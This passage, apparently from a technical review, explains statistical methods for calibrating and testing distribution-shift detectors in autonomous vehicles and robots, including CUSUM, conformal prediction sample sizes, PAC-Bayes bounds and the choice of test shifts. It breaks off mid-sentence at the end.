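Another approach is to model the dependence. Several recent detectors monitor the errors of a module that predicts the paths of other vehicles. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats shift detection as finding when the distribution of these errors changes from f to g. The classic solution is a CUSUM, a running sum that adds ln(g/f) for each new error, never falls below zero, and raises an alarm at a threshold b. For independent errors, Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that the mean time to a false alarm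 is at least e^b steps. At ten steps a second, a mean of 100 hours is 3.6 million steps, so a b of about 15.1 is enough. If each step after the shift adds 1 on average, the alarm takes about 15 steps. If each adds 0.1, it takes about 150 steps, or 15 seconds. Making the false-alarm requirement ten times stricter adds 2.3 to b and lengthens the delay by about 15%.

The independence assumption is again wrong for driving, because large prediction errors cluster in time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) therefore fits a hidden Markov model in which normal driving switches between modes with small errors and modes with large ones. A run of large errors then counts as evidence of a shift only if it is unusual for the way normal driving switches between these modes.

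These detectors also rely on an estimate of how errors are distributed after a shift. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the mean detection delay rose from 8.2 steps with the true post-shift distribution to 12.4 steps with no knowledge of it. The false-alarm rate remained stable because it depends on the model of normal errors. The main concern for false alarms is therefore a mistake in that model, which could show up when a vehicle drives through an ordinary tunnel that the model doesn't cover.

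No method here offers a distribution-free guarantee against any false alarm during a drive of correlated video, so it is sensible to treat the theoretical bound as a design aid and measure the false-alarm rate directly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does this for a monitor of text classifiers. The paper uses a martingale threshold but calls the resulting false-alarm bound nominal, because the monitor compares all new data with one frozen reference set and the bound hasn't been proved to hold in that case. It then counts the alarms when the monitor runs on complete streams without a shift. A vehicle detector could be tested the same way on complete normal drives, as long and as varied as those in service. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such drives have a false alarm takes 299 independent drives without one, whatever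 martingale the detector uses.

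## Guaranteeing an error rate from a few dozen episodes

A team can set a detector's threshold by a rule that limits one of the error rates in advance, instead of tuning it by trial and error and measuring the error rates afterwards. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks new data against old, provides such a rule for almost any score and needs only a few dozen examples. Another method proves a bound on the vehicle's task performance during training, then tests whether new conditions violate it. Both methods have mathematical proofs, but these cover less than a phrase like "guaranteed 5% miss rate" suggests.

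### Ranking a new score among dangerous examples

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. The method is different from recency prediction, which Rachel Luo also led the work on. It was designed to warn of unsafe situations, not to detect shift, but its ranking step works for any score, including a shift score.

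Suppose a team has recorded 19 foggy drives on which its shift detector should alarm. For each drive, the team notes the highest shift score before the alarm deadline. It then sets the threshold at the lowest of these 19 peaks, so the detector would have caught all 19 drives. The detector will miss a new foggy drive only if that drive's peak is lower than all 19. If the new drive is exchangeable with the old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the probability of a miss is 1/20, or 5%.

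In general, there are M dangerous examples, and the new one takes place r in the combined ranking, counted from the most alarming score to the least. The detector alarms if r/(M + 1) ≤ 1 − ε, with ties broken at random. The places that lead to a miss number ε(M + 1), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds less than one place, and each place has probability 1/(M + 1), so

P(miss) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

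To meet a target ε*, Luo and colleagues set ε = ε* − 1/(M + 1).

The proof makes no assumption about how good the score is or how its values are distributed. It also uses only the dangerous examples, so a team can collect extra foggy ones without matching how often fog occurs on the road. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples to make the dangerous ones more common, their results hardly changed. But the guarantee covers only dangers of the same kind as those used for calibration, so a threshold calibrated on fog has no guaranteed error rate for glare.

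### When there are too few examples

With 18 foggy drives, each place in the ranking has probability 1/19, or 5.3%. Allowing a miss at even one place would exceed the 5% target, so the detector has to alarm on every drive. Meeting a target of ε without alarming on every drive therefore requires at least 1/ε − 1 dangerous examples, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. The formula of Luo and colleagues requires one more because it rounds slightly conservatively.

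A rule that sometimes alarms at random can do only slightly better than one that always alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the ranking has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (M + 1)ε. For a 5% miss target, this minimum is 50% with 9 examples and 75% with 4. They suspect that the same limit holds for every rule that works with any distribution of scores.

They recommend about 30 examples for a 5% target. The ten or so beyond the minimum of 19 reduce misses but not false alarms. With 19 to 38 examples, the threshold is the lowest peak in the set, so adding examples can lower the threshold but never raise it. The team can move up to the second-lowest peak once it has 39 examples, because two places out of 40 is exactly 5%.

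### Driver warnings and robot grasps

For the driving test, Luo and colleagues used Trajectron++, a network that predicts the paths of other road users. They used the predicted distance to the other road user as the score, adjusted so that someone ahead counted as closer than someone to the side. They classed a situation as dangerous if the true distance, adjusted the same way, fell below a chosen limit.

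Trajectories from the same scene are correlated, so the researchers drew only one at random from each scene. The nuScenes calibration data contained 50 to 70 dangerous examples. Over 100 random splits into calibration and test data, the average miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. The results were similar on a larger dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, with about 50 dangerous examples for calibration.

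The false-alarm figure is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only one road user per scene. A car has to monitor everyone around it, and each of them is another chance for a false alarm. "Dangerous" was also a broad category. The calibration split has 105 scenes, so if each supplied one trajectory, roughly half to two thirds of them counted as dangerous. The researchers also pooled and reshuffled the recordings before each split, so calibration and test data came from the same conditions. The test therefore confirms the theorem where its assumption holds, but can't show whether that would be the case on a new road.

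The second test used a robot gripper and a network that predicts whether a grasp will succeed. With a 5% miss target, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. With a 10% target, it missed 10% and false alarms fell to 4%.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's prediction with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%. A random score is equally likely to trigger an alarm on a good grasp and a bad one, so a threshold that catches 95% of the bad grasps also triggers false alarms on 95% of the good ones. The guarantee on misses therefore does not show that a detector is useful. For example, in tests by Keser and colleagues, GradNorm missed 94% of the synthetic objects at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is almost the same as a random score would miss. Calibrating it to miss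 only 5% would probably make it raise alarms on most normal images.

### An average over calibration sets

The 5% in the fog example is an average over all the sets of 19 drives the team might have recorded. The team has only one set, and the threshold from it stays in the vehicle. If those 19 drives happened to be in thick fog, even their lowest peak is high, and the detector will miss more than 5% of later foggy drives.

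The calibrated detector has a true miss rate above 5% only if all 19 peaks were above the lowest 5% of the peaks that foggy drives produce. If the drives are independent, the probability of that is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The probability that the true miss rate is above 10% is 0.90¹⁹, or 14%. With 59 drives, the probability that it is above 5% falls to 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, which is the same calculation as in the 59-episode rule.

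*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that if the threshold is the k-th lowest of M independent peaks, with no ties, the true miss rate follows a Beta(k, M + 1 − k) distribution. The table applies this to a 5% target.

| Dangerous examples | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that this detector exceeds 5% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | lowest peak | 5.0% | 38% | 4.8 points |
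| 100 | 5th lowest | 5.0% | 44% | 2.1 points |
| 999 | 50th lowest | 5.0% | 48% | 0.7 points |
| 59 | lowest peak | 1.7% | 4.8% | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 2nd lowest | 2.0% | 3.7% | 1.4 points |

In the first three rows, which follow the average rule, more examples reduce how far the detector exceeds its target but don't make it less likely to do so. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore advises choosing a calibration set large enough to limit these fluctuations. The last two rows use a stricter threshold, so the detector at hand meets the target with at least 95% confidence.

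The spread in the Lyft results is about what this theory predicts. At a 4% target, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0019 across the 100 splits. Luo and colleagues call this very low, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target. If the calibration and test sets each had about 50 dangerous examples, chance alone would produce a spread of nearly 4 points. The result supports their claim that misses were not strongly correlated, but it doesn't show that each calibrated system stayed near 4%.

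Luo and colleagues argue that an average guarantee is good enough for an individual driver, who will seldom face more than one collision, but concede that it's less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. If every car uses the same threshold, one unlucky calibration set affects all of them, and the misses won't average out across the fleet. People deciding whether to rely on a perception module are usually judging one particular detector that will go into many vehicles, so the per-detector guarantee is the relevant one.

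Two recent papers adjust the threshold to provide such a guarantee. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compares calibration sets of 1,000 and 100 examples in simulation. With 100, the results vary too much for the average guarantee to be a useful guide to any one model. The paper proposes a different quantile that ensures a minimum coverage with a stated confidence.

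*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) provides an algorithm called Small-Sample Beta Correction. For each possible threshold, it uses the Beta distribution to calculate the probability of meeting the target, then picks the least strict threshold that meets it with the required confidence. With 100 foggy drives, a 5% target and 95% confidence, it sets the threshold at the second-lowest peak. With 58 drives, it reports that no threshold qualifies. Another version applies to the error rate over a fixed number of future cases instead of the long-run rate.

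### Does ordinary statistics need 1/ε² examples?

Luo and colleagues present their method as far more economical than ordinary statistics. Conformal calibration needs on the order of 1/ε dangerous examples, they write, whereas standard analysis needs on the order of 1/ε². Their second figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average can stray from the true one. Even if the test produces no misses, it requires

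M ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With both ε and δ at 5%, that comes to 600 examples. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) uses the same formula for the size that a calibration set must exceed, with ε as the permitted error rate.

But Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rare errors because it allows for as much variation as an error rate near 50% would produce, and a rate near zero varies much less. If there are no misses, the exact bound behind the 59-episode rule needs only about ln(1/δ)/ε examples, which grows with 1/ε rather than the 1/ε² of Hoeffding's inequality.

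| Target miss rate | Average guarantee | Exact bound, no misses | Hoeffding, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |

The real saving is therefore about a factor of three, and it comes from accepting a weaker guarantee. Readers could already have worked this out from the 2012 paper, which offers a binomial condition as an alternative to the Hoeffding formula. Luo and colleagues are right that 30 dangerous examples can't prove a miss rate below 5% with high confidence, because the 95% upper bound is 9.5% even with no misses. But calibrating a detector on 30 examples doesn't prove that its miss rate is below 5% either.

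Showing that a detector's miss rate is below a limit takes a very large sample when the true rate is close to that limit. If the true rate is 4% and the limit is 5%, it takes more than a thousand episodes, because the test has to distinguish rates one percentage point apart. Conformal calibration avoids this problem by moving the threshold until misses are rare enough, which causes more false alarms.

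The conformal guarantee has the advantage of weaker assumptions. The exact bound assumes independent episodes from stable conditions, while the conformal guarantee, which is an average one, requires only that each new case be exchangeable with the calibration set. It holds for each new case separately, even when several come from the same drive and are strongly correlated with one another.

### Choosing and scoring a threshold on the same episodes

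A team that sets the threshold at the lowest of 19 peaks will always count zero misses on those 19 drives, so that count can't test the threshold. On new drives, the miss rate still averages 5%, and the 95% upper bound for this detector is 14.6%.

Choosing between several detectors makes the problem worse. Suppose ten candidates each miss 10% of foggy drives, and the team tests them all on the same 20 foggy drives. If their misses are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one detector flags all 20. The team would pick that one and report no misses. Real detectors tend to miss the same drives, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

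Fitting the score to the calibration drives also reuses data. A network trained to recognise those 20 foggy drives will usually score them higher than new ones. The new drives are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the conformal guarantee fails too.

As an exception, when data are scarce, a team can get a valid bound from the calibration drives themselves using the Beta distribution, provided the score is already fixed and the team decides in advance which place in the ranking will be the threshold. A team with 80 independent foggy drives can set the threshold at the lowest peak and claim an upper bound of 3.7% on the miss rate. If it instead uses 20 drives to set the threshold and 60 to test it, with no misses allowed, the detector passes only if the lowest of all 80 peaks comes from one of the 20 calibration drives. The probability of that is 25%.

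How to split a small set therefore depends on what the team still has to decide. Many shift detectors learn only from normal data, so the team can use all the foggy drives for calibration. If it also wants to compare scores, it could use 21 of the 80 drives for that and keep 59 for the threshold. The team can then measure false alarms on normal drives that weren't used to fit the score, since the threshold came from foggy drives alone. If the team raises the threshold because the false-alarm rate is too high, it needs new foggy drives to support any claim about misses. Drives from the same foggy morning belong in the same part of any split, or the parts won't be independent.

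Repeated splitting makes the result depend less on one arbitrary division, but it doesn't add data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which describes a monitor for two-armed robots, randomly splits its normal runs in half 32 times. Each time, it sets a threshold on one half and evaluates that threshold on the other. It then averages the 32 thresholds. The average depends on practically all the runs, so no unused runs remain to test it.

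*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) shows how to fit and calibrate on the same dangerous examples without losing the guarantee. A person watches simulated flights of a quadcopter drone and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at that moment. In later flights, it raises an alarm if the current state is closer than a distance r to any stored state.

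To choose r, the system measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour, excluding the state itself so that the distances aren't artificially small. It then ranks these distances and sets r to the one that corresponds to the target miss rate. Feldman and colleagues prove that the average miss rate stays within this target. A refined version reduces false alarms by also using the drone's distance to states from safe flights.

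They compared this with standard classifiers on 25 unsafe flights. The classifiers needed separate data for fitting and calibration, so 15 flights were used for fitting and 10 for calibration. Ten calibration flights can't guarantee an average miss rate below 1/11, or 9%, whereas using all 25 allows a guarantee as low as 1/26, or 4%. The new method's detection performance roughly matched that of the best classifier, a random forest with balanced classes, and was better than that of the others.

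The guarantee covers whole flights because the last state of an unsafe flight is exchangeable with the stored states, and an alarm at any earlier point also counts. But an alarm at the moment the flight becomes unsafe counts too, when it may be too late to act. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping flights early or storing a state from several steps before the failure. For a vehicle, the calibration should use the last moment when the fallback would still work.

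### Calibrating on normal drives

The same ranking can limit false alarms if the calibration examples are normal drives. With 19 such drives, the team sets the threshold at the highest peak, and a new normal drive exceeds it with probability 5% on average. If the highest normal peak is below the lowest foggy peak, a threshold between them meets both 5% targets. If the peaks overlap, the team has to give up one target or find a better score.

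Many recent robot monitors use only normal runs, because failures are rare and expensive to collect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges that its calibration limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects failures, which would require failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions. It also acknowledges that the monitor may still raise frequent false alarms in unfamiliar conditions that the robot handles well. The guarantee in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise covers only successful runs under familiar conditions.

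With few calibration runs, the choice of quantile also affects the error rate noticeably. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores, without the finite-sample correction, and so describes its error level as approximate. With 20 normal runs and a 5% target, the plain quantile is the 19th smallest score. A new normal run exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the target. The corrected quantile is the 20th smallest score, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%.

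*Robot-WATCHDOG* also lets the threshold vary during a run, which makes sense if every run passes through the same stages at the same pace. The perturbation paper uses a constant threshold because a shift can change how fast the robot works, so the same second in two runs may fall at different stages of the task. Drives vary in pace even more, which favours a constant threshold or one tied to position on the route.

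### When conditions change after calibration

Conformal guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set, which is awkward for a device meant to detect change. Feldman and colleagues work out how much the guarantee weakens. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of dangerous cases. With N calibration examples, their bound on the average miss rate becomes

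ε + [N/(N + 1)] · (2d − d²)

For N = 25, ε = 5% and d = 0.1, the limit is 23%, but a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. The threshold depends only on the old data, and by definition no event's probability can change by more than d, so the average miss rate is at most ε + d, or 15%. Even that limit may be too loose to be useful. Lu and colleagues found a distance of at least 0.33 between cut-in recordings from two regions. If dangerous cases differed that much, a 5% guarantee from one region would become a limit of 38% or more in the other.

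Only changes in the dangerous cases themselves affect the guarantee. If a new route has more fog of the same kind, d is zero. Feldman and colleagues also varied how often their simulated drone started on each side of a room, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. The miss rate stayed near the 5% target as long as the calibration set included both kinds of collision, but rose sharply when one was missing.

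The fallback can change the conditions the detector was calibrated for. Feldman and colleagues used the alarm region to improve a drone controller that crashed in 52% of runs. When they made the controller avoid the region at all times, it still crashed in 32% of 50 runs. The drone flew different paths, and its crashes moved to the corners of obstacles, where the calibration data had few examples. When the controller flew as before and switched to a backup only on an alarm, it crashed in 14% of runs. A team that changes how a vehicle drives after calibrating its detector may therefore need new calibration data, even if the roads and weather stay the same.

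*SAFECAST* (2026) calibrates a failure detector for robots that follow written instructions, and addresses the case where the images or instructions change after calibration. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set after such a change, which is feasible if 50 dangerous examples are enough. But this doesn't help on the first day of a new condition, when a shift detector matters most.

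### Testing whether performance has dropped

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector based on how well the robot performs its task, without ranking scores. Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. A shift counts only if it raises the expected cost above its level in the training conditions.

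The method starts with a bound on that level. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Before seeing any data, the researchers choose a probability distribution over possible controllers. Training changes this distribution, and they then draw one controller from the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, this controller's expected cost in the training conditions is no higher than

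C̄ = C_S + √R, where R = [D₂ + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)

Here C_S is the average cost over m training episodes, and D₂ measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point. The bound is tight if the controller performs well, the training set is large and training didn't change the distribution much. A matching lower bound is C_S − √R.

The robot then completes n episodes in the new conditions, with average cost C_new. The detector allows a margin for chance, γ = √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)), and gives one of three verdicts:

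| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Shifted | C_new − γ is above the upper bound |
| Not shifted | C_new + γ is at or below the lower bound |
| Unknown | neither |

The chances of a wrong "shifted" verdict and a wrong "not shifted" verdict are each at most δ + δ′. Farid and colleagues usually set δ to 1% and δ + δ′ to 5%. Their p-value version performs slightly better but doesn't limit both error rates.

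The guarantee's false-negative rate counts only the cases in which the detector wrongly gives the all-clear, so it isn't the same as a miss rate. If conditions are harmful and the detector answers "unknown", the vehicle receives no alarm, but this doesn't count as an error. A detector that always answered "unknown" would therefore satisfy both limits. The limit applies to a vehicle's misses only if "unknown" also triggers a fallback, and then every "unknown" in normal conditions becomes a false alarm.

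In the grasping test, the upper bound on the failure rate was 10%. With δ′ at 4%, a "shifted" verdict takes 2 episodes if every grasp fails, 11 if half fail and 161 if a fifth fail. An all-clear takes more than 160 episodes without a single failure, because the lower bound can't be above 10%. The lower the failure rate of a controller or perception module, the harder it is to show that new conditions haven't raised it.

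The guarantee also requires a lot of training data, even if the test is short. The grasping bound used 500 simulated mugs, and the drone bound used 10,000 simulated environments, after another 10,000 for choosing the starting distribution. The formula above gives a margin √R of at least 0.14 for 500 mugs, so the reported bound of 0.10 probably comes from a tighter variant. In return, the guarantee is close to a per-detector one. The bound has at most a 1% chance of being wrong for the chosen controller; otherwise, that controller's risk of a false alarm is at most 4% per test.

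The detector recognised a change from mugs to bowls after 4 grasps in simulation and after 3 on a real robot arm. These figures come from checking the result after every grasp, whereas the error limit holds for a number of episodes fixed in advance. When Farid and colleagues spread the mugs over a wider area, the detector on the real arm reported a shift only at the widest range, 0.5 metres compared with 0.1 in training.

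For the drone, the cost depended on how close it came to an obstacle. Farid and colleagues simulated 2,000 tests of ten flights at each level of difficulty and compared their detector with two common OOD scores, maximum softmax probability (the network's confidence in its top choice) and MaxLogit (its largest raw output). Their detector gave no wrong verdicts, but it often returned "unknown" when the new conditions were only slightly harder or easier than the training conditions. The two OOD scores responded to smaller increases in difficulty, but they exceeded the intended 5% false-alarm rate even in the training conditions and also raised alarms when flying became easier.

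The detectors differed most clearly in environments with four randomly placed obstacles instead of nine, where the drone's average cost was 0.02 lower than in training. The confidence score flagged 100% of these tests and MaxLogit flagged 98.6%, while the task-based detector flagged 0.1%. The two OOD scores correctly detected that the environments had changed, so their flags count as false alarms only if the tests are labeled by whether the change did harm.

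In ten-flight tests with a real drone, the task-based detector detected the wind from a fan at full strength, about 5 metres per second. The drone's controller received only depth images, which don't show wind, so no detector that relies on the controller's output could have detected it. In another ten flights, the environments were deliberately made harder, with narrower gaps between the obstacles, but the evidence wasn't strong enough for the task-based detector to report a shift.

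A similar detector for a perception module could track the share of road users that the module overlooks in each drive. This requires finding out afterwards what the module should have detected, and the alarm comes only after several drives. Farid and colleagues note that their detector can respond only after the robot has performed poorly, and suggest using predicted performance instead. Until that works, a fleet operator could use the method to decide whether to keep operating in a new city, but a car couldn't use it to decide when to brake.

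## Misses and the choice of shifts to test

A team can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate from a random sample of ordinary trips in the fleet's service area. There is no ready-made population of shifts to sample for the miss rate, so the team has to decide how many cases of dense fog, scratched lenses, flooded streets or a horse on the road to put in its test. Two teams can test the same detector at the same threshold, make no mistakes, and still report very different miss rates because they chose different shifts.

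### One miss rate for every mix

Suppose the shifts fall into K types. If type k makes up a share wₖ of all shifted episodes and the detector misses a fraction mₖ of that type, the overall miss rate is

m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K·m_K

where the weights add up to 1. GradNorm, which missed 6% of foggy images and 94% of images with pasted-in objects, shows how much the weights can matter. If nine in ten shifted images show fog, its overall miss rate is 15%. With equal numbers of both it is 50%, and if nine in ten contain a pasted object it is 85%. Moving a share δ of the weight from type a to type b changes the total by δ(m_b − m_a), so every 10 points that move from fog to objects add 8.8 points to GradNorm's miss rate.

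An overall miss rate is hard to use unless the miss rate for each type of shift is also published. An operator can then weight those rates by how often each shift occurs in its own service area, using weather records and fleet logs, and recalculate when it expands to another city. This works only if each type of shift, such as fog, is similar in the new city to what was tested.

Shifts that nobody thought of have no measured miss rate, and their share of all shifts, w₀, is a guess. The overall miss rate could be as high as (1 − w₀)·m + w₀, where m is the miss rate for the known types. If m is 5% and one shift in ten is unforeseen, this upper limit is 14.5%.

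### Ten types with ten episodes each

Testing each type of shift separately requires many episodes. If a detector misses none of 100 shifted episodes, the exact 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3.0%. If those episodes are split evenly among ten types, the bound for any one type is 26%. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 99.5% confidence, which raises it to 41%.

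The 3.0% bound holds for a vehicle that meets all ten types equally often. But a detector could miss a quarter of the episodes of one type and none of the others, and its average miss rate would still be 2.5%. There would be a 6% chance of seeing no misses in ten episodes of that type. If that type later makes up half of all shifts, the bound on the overall miss rate from the same test with no misses rises to 13%.

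Getting each type's bound down to 5% takes 59 episodes per type, or 590 in total. If all ten bounds have to hold at once, it takes 104 per type, or 1,040. Few teams can record that many foggy, snowy and dusty drives, so it makes sense to separate types only where the detector is likely to behave differently. Light rain by day and light rain at dusk can probably share a bound, but fog and unfamiliar objects need separate ones, as GradNorm's results show.

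Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, found that in real images, too, an average over all conditions hides a high miss rate in one of them. They studied missed objects rather than missed shifts. Their rule sets the confidence threshold of a fixed YOLOv8x network so that it misses at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. On DAWN, a set of 1,027 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of the objects in fog and exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. A separate threshold for each kind of weather kept the average miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%.

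Results were worse at night, when a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of the objects in BDD100K, a larger driving dataset. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. They also require the car to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried couldn't isolate fog. A team that sets a shift detector's threshold separately for each type of shift would have the same problem, since the detector is partly meant to recognise the type.

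### Where shifted episodes come from

No single source of shifted data is both realistic and plentiful.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded bad weather | real weather on real sensors | few recordings, often from the same few days |
| Other cities | large amounts of data, labelled by location | many things change at once |
| Synthetic corruptions | the same scene with and without the shift | only the modelled part of the weather changes |
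| Simulators | rare and dangerous cases with known answers | every image differs from a real one |
| Staged tests | real sensors and a known starting time | few runs, in conditions chosen by hand |

Real bad-weather collections are small. Besides DAWN, Taylor and colleagues list Foggy Driving, which has 101 images. Even if every image were an independent foggy episode and the detector flagged them all, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 2.9%, which is too high to show that the detector meets a 1% requirement. Single images also can't show how quickly the detector alarms.

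Data from other cities is easier to get, but the results are harder to interpret. Keser and colleagues include the Indian Driving Dataset in their benchmark as a combined shift, because it contains new objects and its surroundings differ from the German streets on which their monitor is trained. An alarm on this dataset doesn't show which difference triggered it. The detector might respond to the colour of the light and still miss an unfamiliar vehicle in Munich.

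Synthetic corruption lets testers change one condition and keep the rest of the scene the same. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog to clear street photographs with Koschmieder's model, which mixes the colour of each pixel with the colour of the fog. A point at distance d keeps a share e^(−βd) of its original contrast, where β measures the fog's density. With β = 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22%. Testers can raise β in steps until the detector alarms. But this fog is uniform and occurs only by day, and the model doesn't add wet roads, glowing headlights or drops on the lens. Keser and colleagues therefore test on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from the ACDC dataset as well as on synthetic fog, rain and lens flare.

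Generative models can change the whole scene. *ClimaOoD* (2025) places unusual objects in generated streets, highways and tunnels under different weather, and uses the images to test four networks that mark unknown objects pixel by pixel. All four did worse in bad weather. In city streets the drop was tiny, with the AUROC of one network falling from 98.1% to 97.8%. In tunnels and at night, average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell by 3 to 5 points. The small drop in city streets may mean that the network copes well with bad weather or that the generated weather is too easy, and only tests on real images could show which.

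Simulators give testers the most control. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, notes that testers can use them to put all kinds of odd objects in many places while keeping the scene visually coherent. Simulators may be especially useful for lidar, for which the review found no dedicated benchmark of unfamiliar data. The main risk is that a detector trained on real images raises alarms because the scene is simulated, in which case it would appear to detect simulated fog perfectly. Running the same scenes in clear weather exposes this problem, because the detector should then raise no alarms.

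In a 2026 benchmark, the ranking of detectors depended on the source of the shift. The benchmark tested nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, using three generated weather effects and four adversarial attacks. The detectors were based on reconstruction, probability density, distance in feature space, or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. Distance-based detectors did best overall and were the most consistent, with density-based ones close behind. Reconstruction-based and GAN-based detectors varied more, particularly under attacks and complex disturbances.

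This is useful evidence against relying on reconstruction error alone. But if the seven conditions count equally, attacks make up 57% of the average, a far larger share than most vehicles will meet. None of the seven is a new city or a new kind of object. The benchmark scores detectors by AUROC, by the area under the precision-recall curve, by F1 (which combines precision and recall) at five thresholds, and by running time. None of these measures gives the miss rate by itself.

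### Holding out whole types

Developers can't collect test data for shifts they never considered, and some of the most dangerous shifts are of this kind. They can imitate this situation by holding out a type of shift they do have data for. For example, the team sets aside all its snow data, chooses the score and threshold using the other types, and then measures the miss rate on snow. It repeats this with each type in turn. If the miss rate is 5% for types used in tuning and 40% for held-out types, the 40% figure is the better guide to how often the detector will miss unforeseen shifts.

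A random split doesn't keep a shift type such as snow out of the tuning data, because both parts then contain it. Related types also have to stay together, since hiding dense fog is pointless if light fog remains in the tuning data. If a detector uses features from a large pretrained network, that network may have been trained on internet examples of the hidden type. Keser and colleagues checked for this and chose networks whose pretraining data didn't overlap with their test sets.

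De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, held out whole types of shift when testing a detector that monitors the prediction of road users' paths. A small network learns to predict the second half of each observed path from the first half, and the shift score is the size of the gradient of the network's error. In one test, the training data came from some cities in dry weather, and the shifted data added two unseen cities, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, and rain, sleet and snow. The detector had an AUROC of 71%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

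That is a large improvement, but an AUROC of 71% is still weak for a safety function. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would mean missing about 81% of shifted cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. The 71% also pools the new cities with the bad weather, so it doesn't show which of them the detector misses.

In a second test, De Vita and colleagues removed all left turns, all right turns or all fast vehicles from the training data and used them as the shift. AUROC was between 70% and 79%, and repeated runs varied noticeably. The removed paths often had lower scores than normal ones, although the method is designed to give shifted data higher scores. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to poor training after the removal of so much data; the speed test, for example, removed the faster half of all paths. The reversal matters because designers must decide before deployment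 whether a high or a low score triggers the alarm. A detector with an AUROC of 71% when low scores trigger the alarm has an AUROC of only 29% when high scores do.

The same detector reached 96% to 99.9% in a driving simulator when distinguishing collisions from safe driving one second before impact. Part of the gap between 71% and these figures comes from the different task. A simple autoencoder also reached 99.9% in the simulated task of merging into traffic, so that test was probably too easy to separate good detectors from poor ones.

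Testing on held-out shift types gives a small sample, because each type counts as one trial no matter how many images it has. If a detector does well on all ten held-out types, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of further types on which it fails is 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 types, with the detector doing well on all of them. Both figures assume that the held-out types are a random sample of all possible shifts, which they can't be, because they include only shifts that someone thought of.

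### Adding simulated episodes to a small real test

A simulator can reduce the number of real drives needed for a given precision, as long as those drives are used to correct it. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this, as does the much older method of control variates. The team recreates each of its n real shifted drives in the simulator and records whether the detector misses in each version. It then simulates N further drives from the same range of conditions. The estimated miss rate is

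(miss rate in the N simulated drives) + (real miss rate − simulated miss rate in the n matched drives)

The second term corrects for the simulator's average error. Suppose that the detector missed 20 of 100 real foggy drives, and the simulated copies gave these results:

| | Miss in simulation | Alarm in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss on the road | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Alarm on the road | 3 | 77 | 80 |
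| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

If the detector then misses 17% of 10,000 further simulated drives, the estimate is 17% + (20% − 18%) = 19%. Its standard error is

√(s_F²/N + s_D²/n)

where s_F² is the variance of the simulated results and s_D² is the variance of the differences between each real drive and its copy. Here these are 0.141 and 0.080, so the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The real drives alone would give 4.0. The 95% interval shrinks from 20% ± 7.8 points to 19% ± 5.6, which is about as precise as 200 real drives.

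Control variates add a factor λ that determines how far to trust the simulator:

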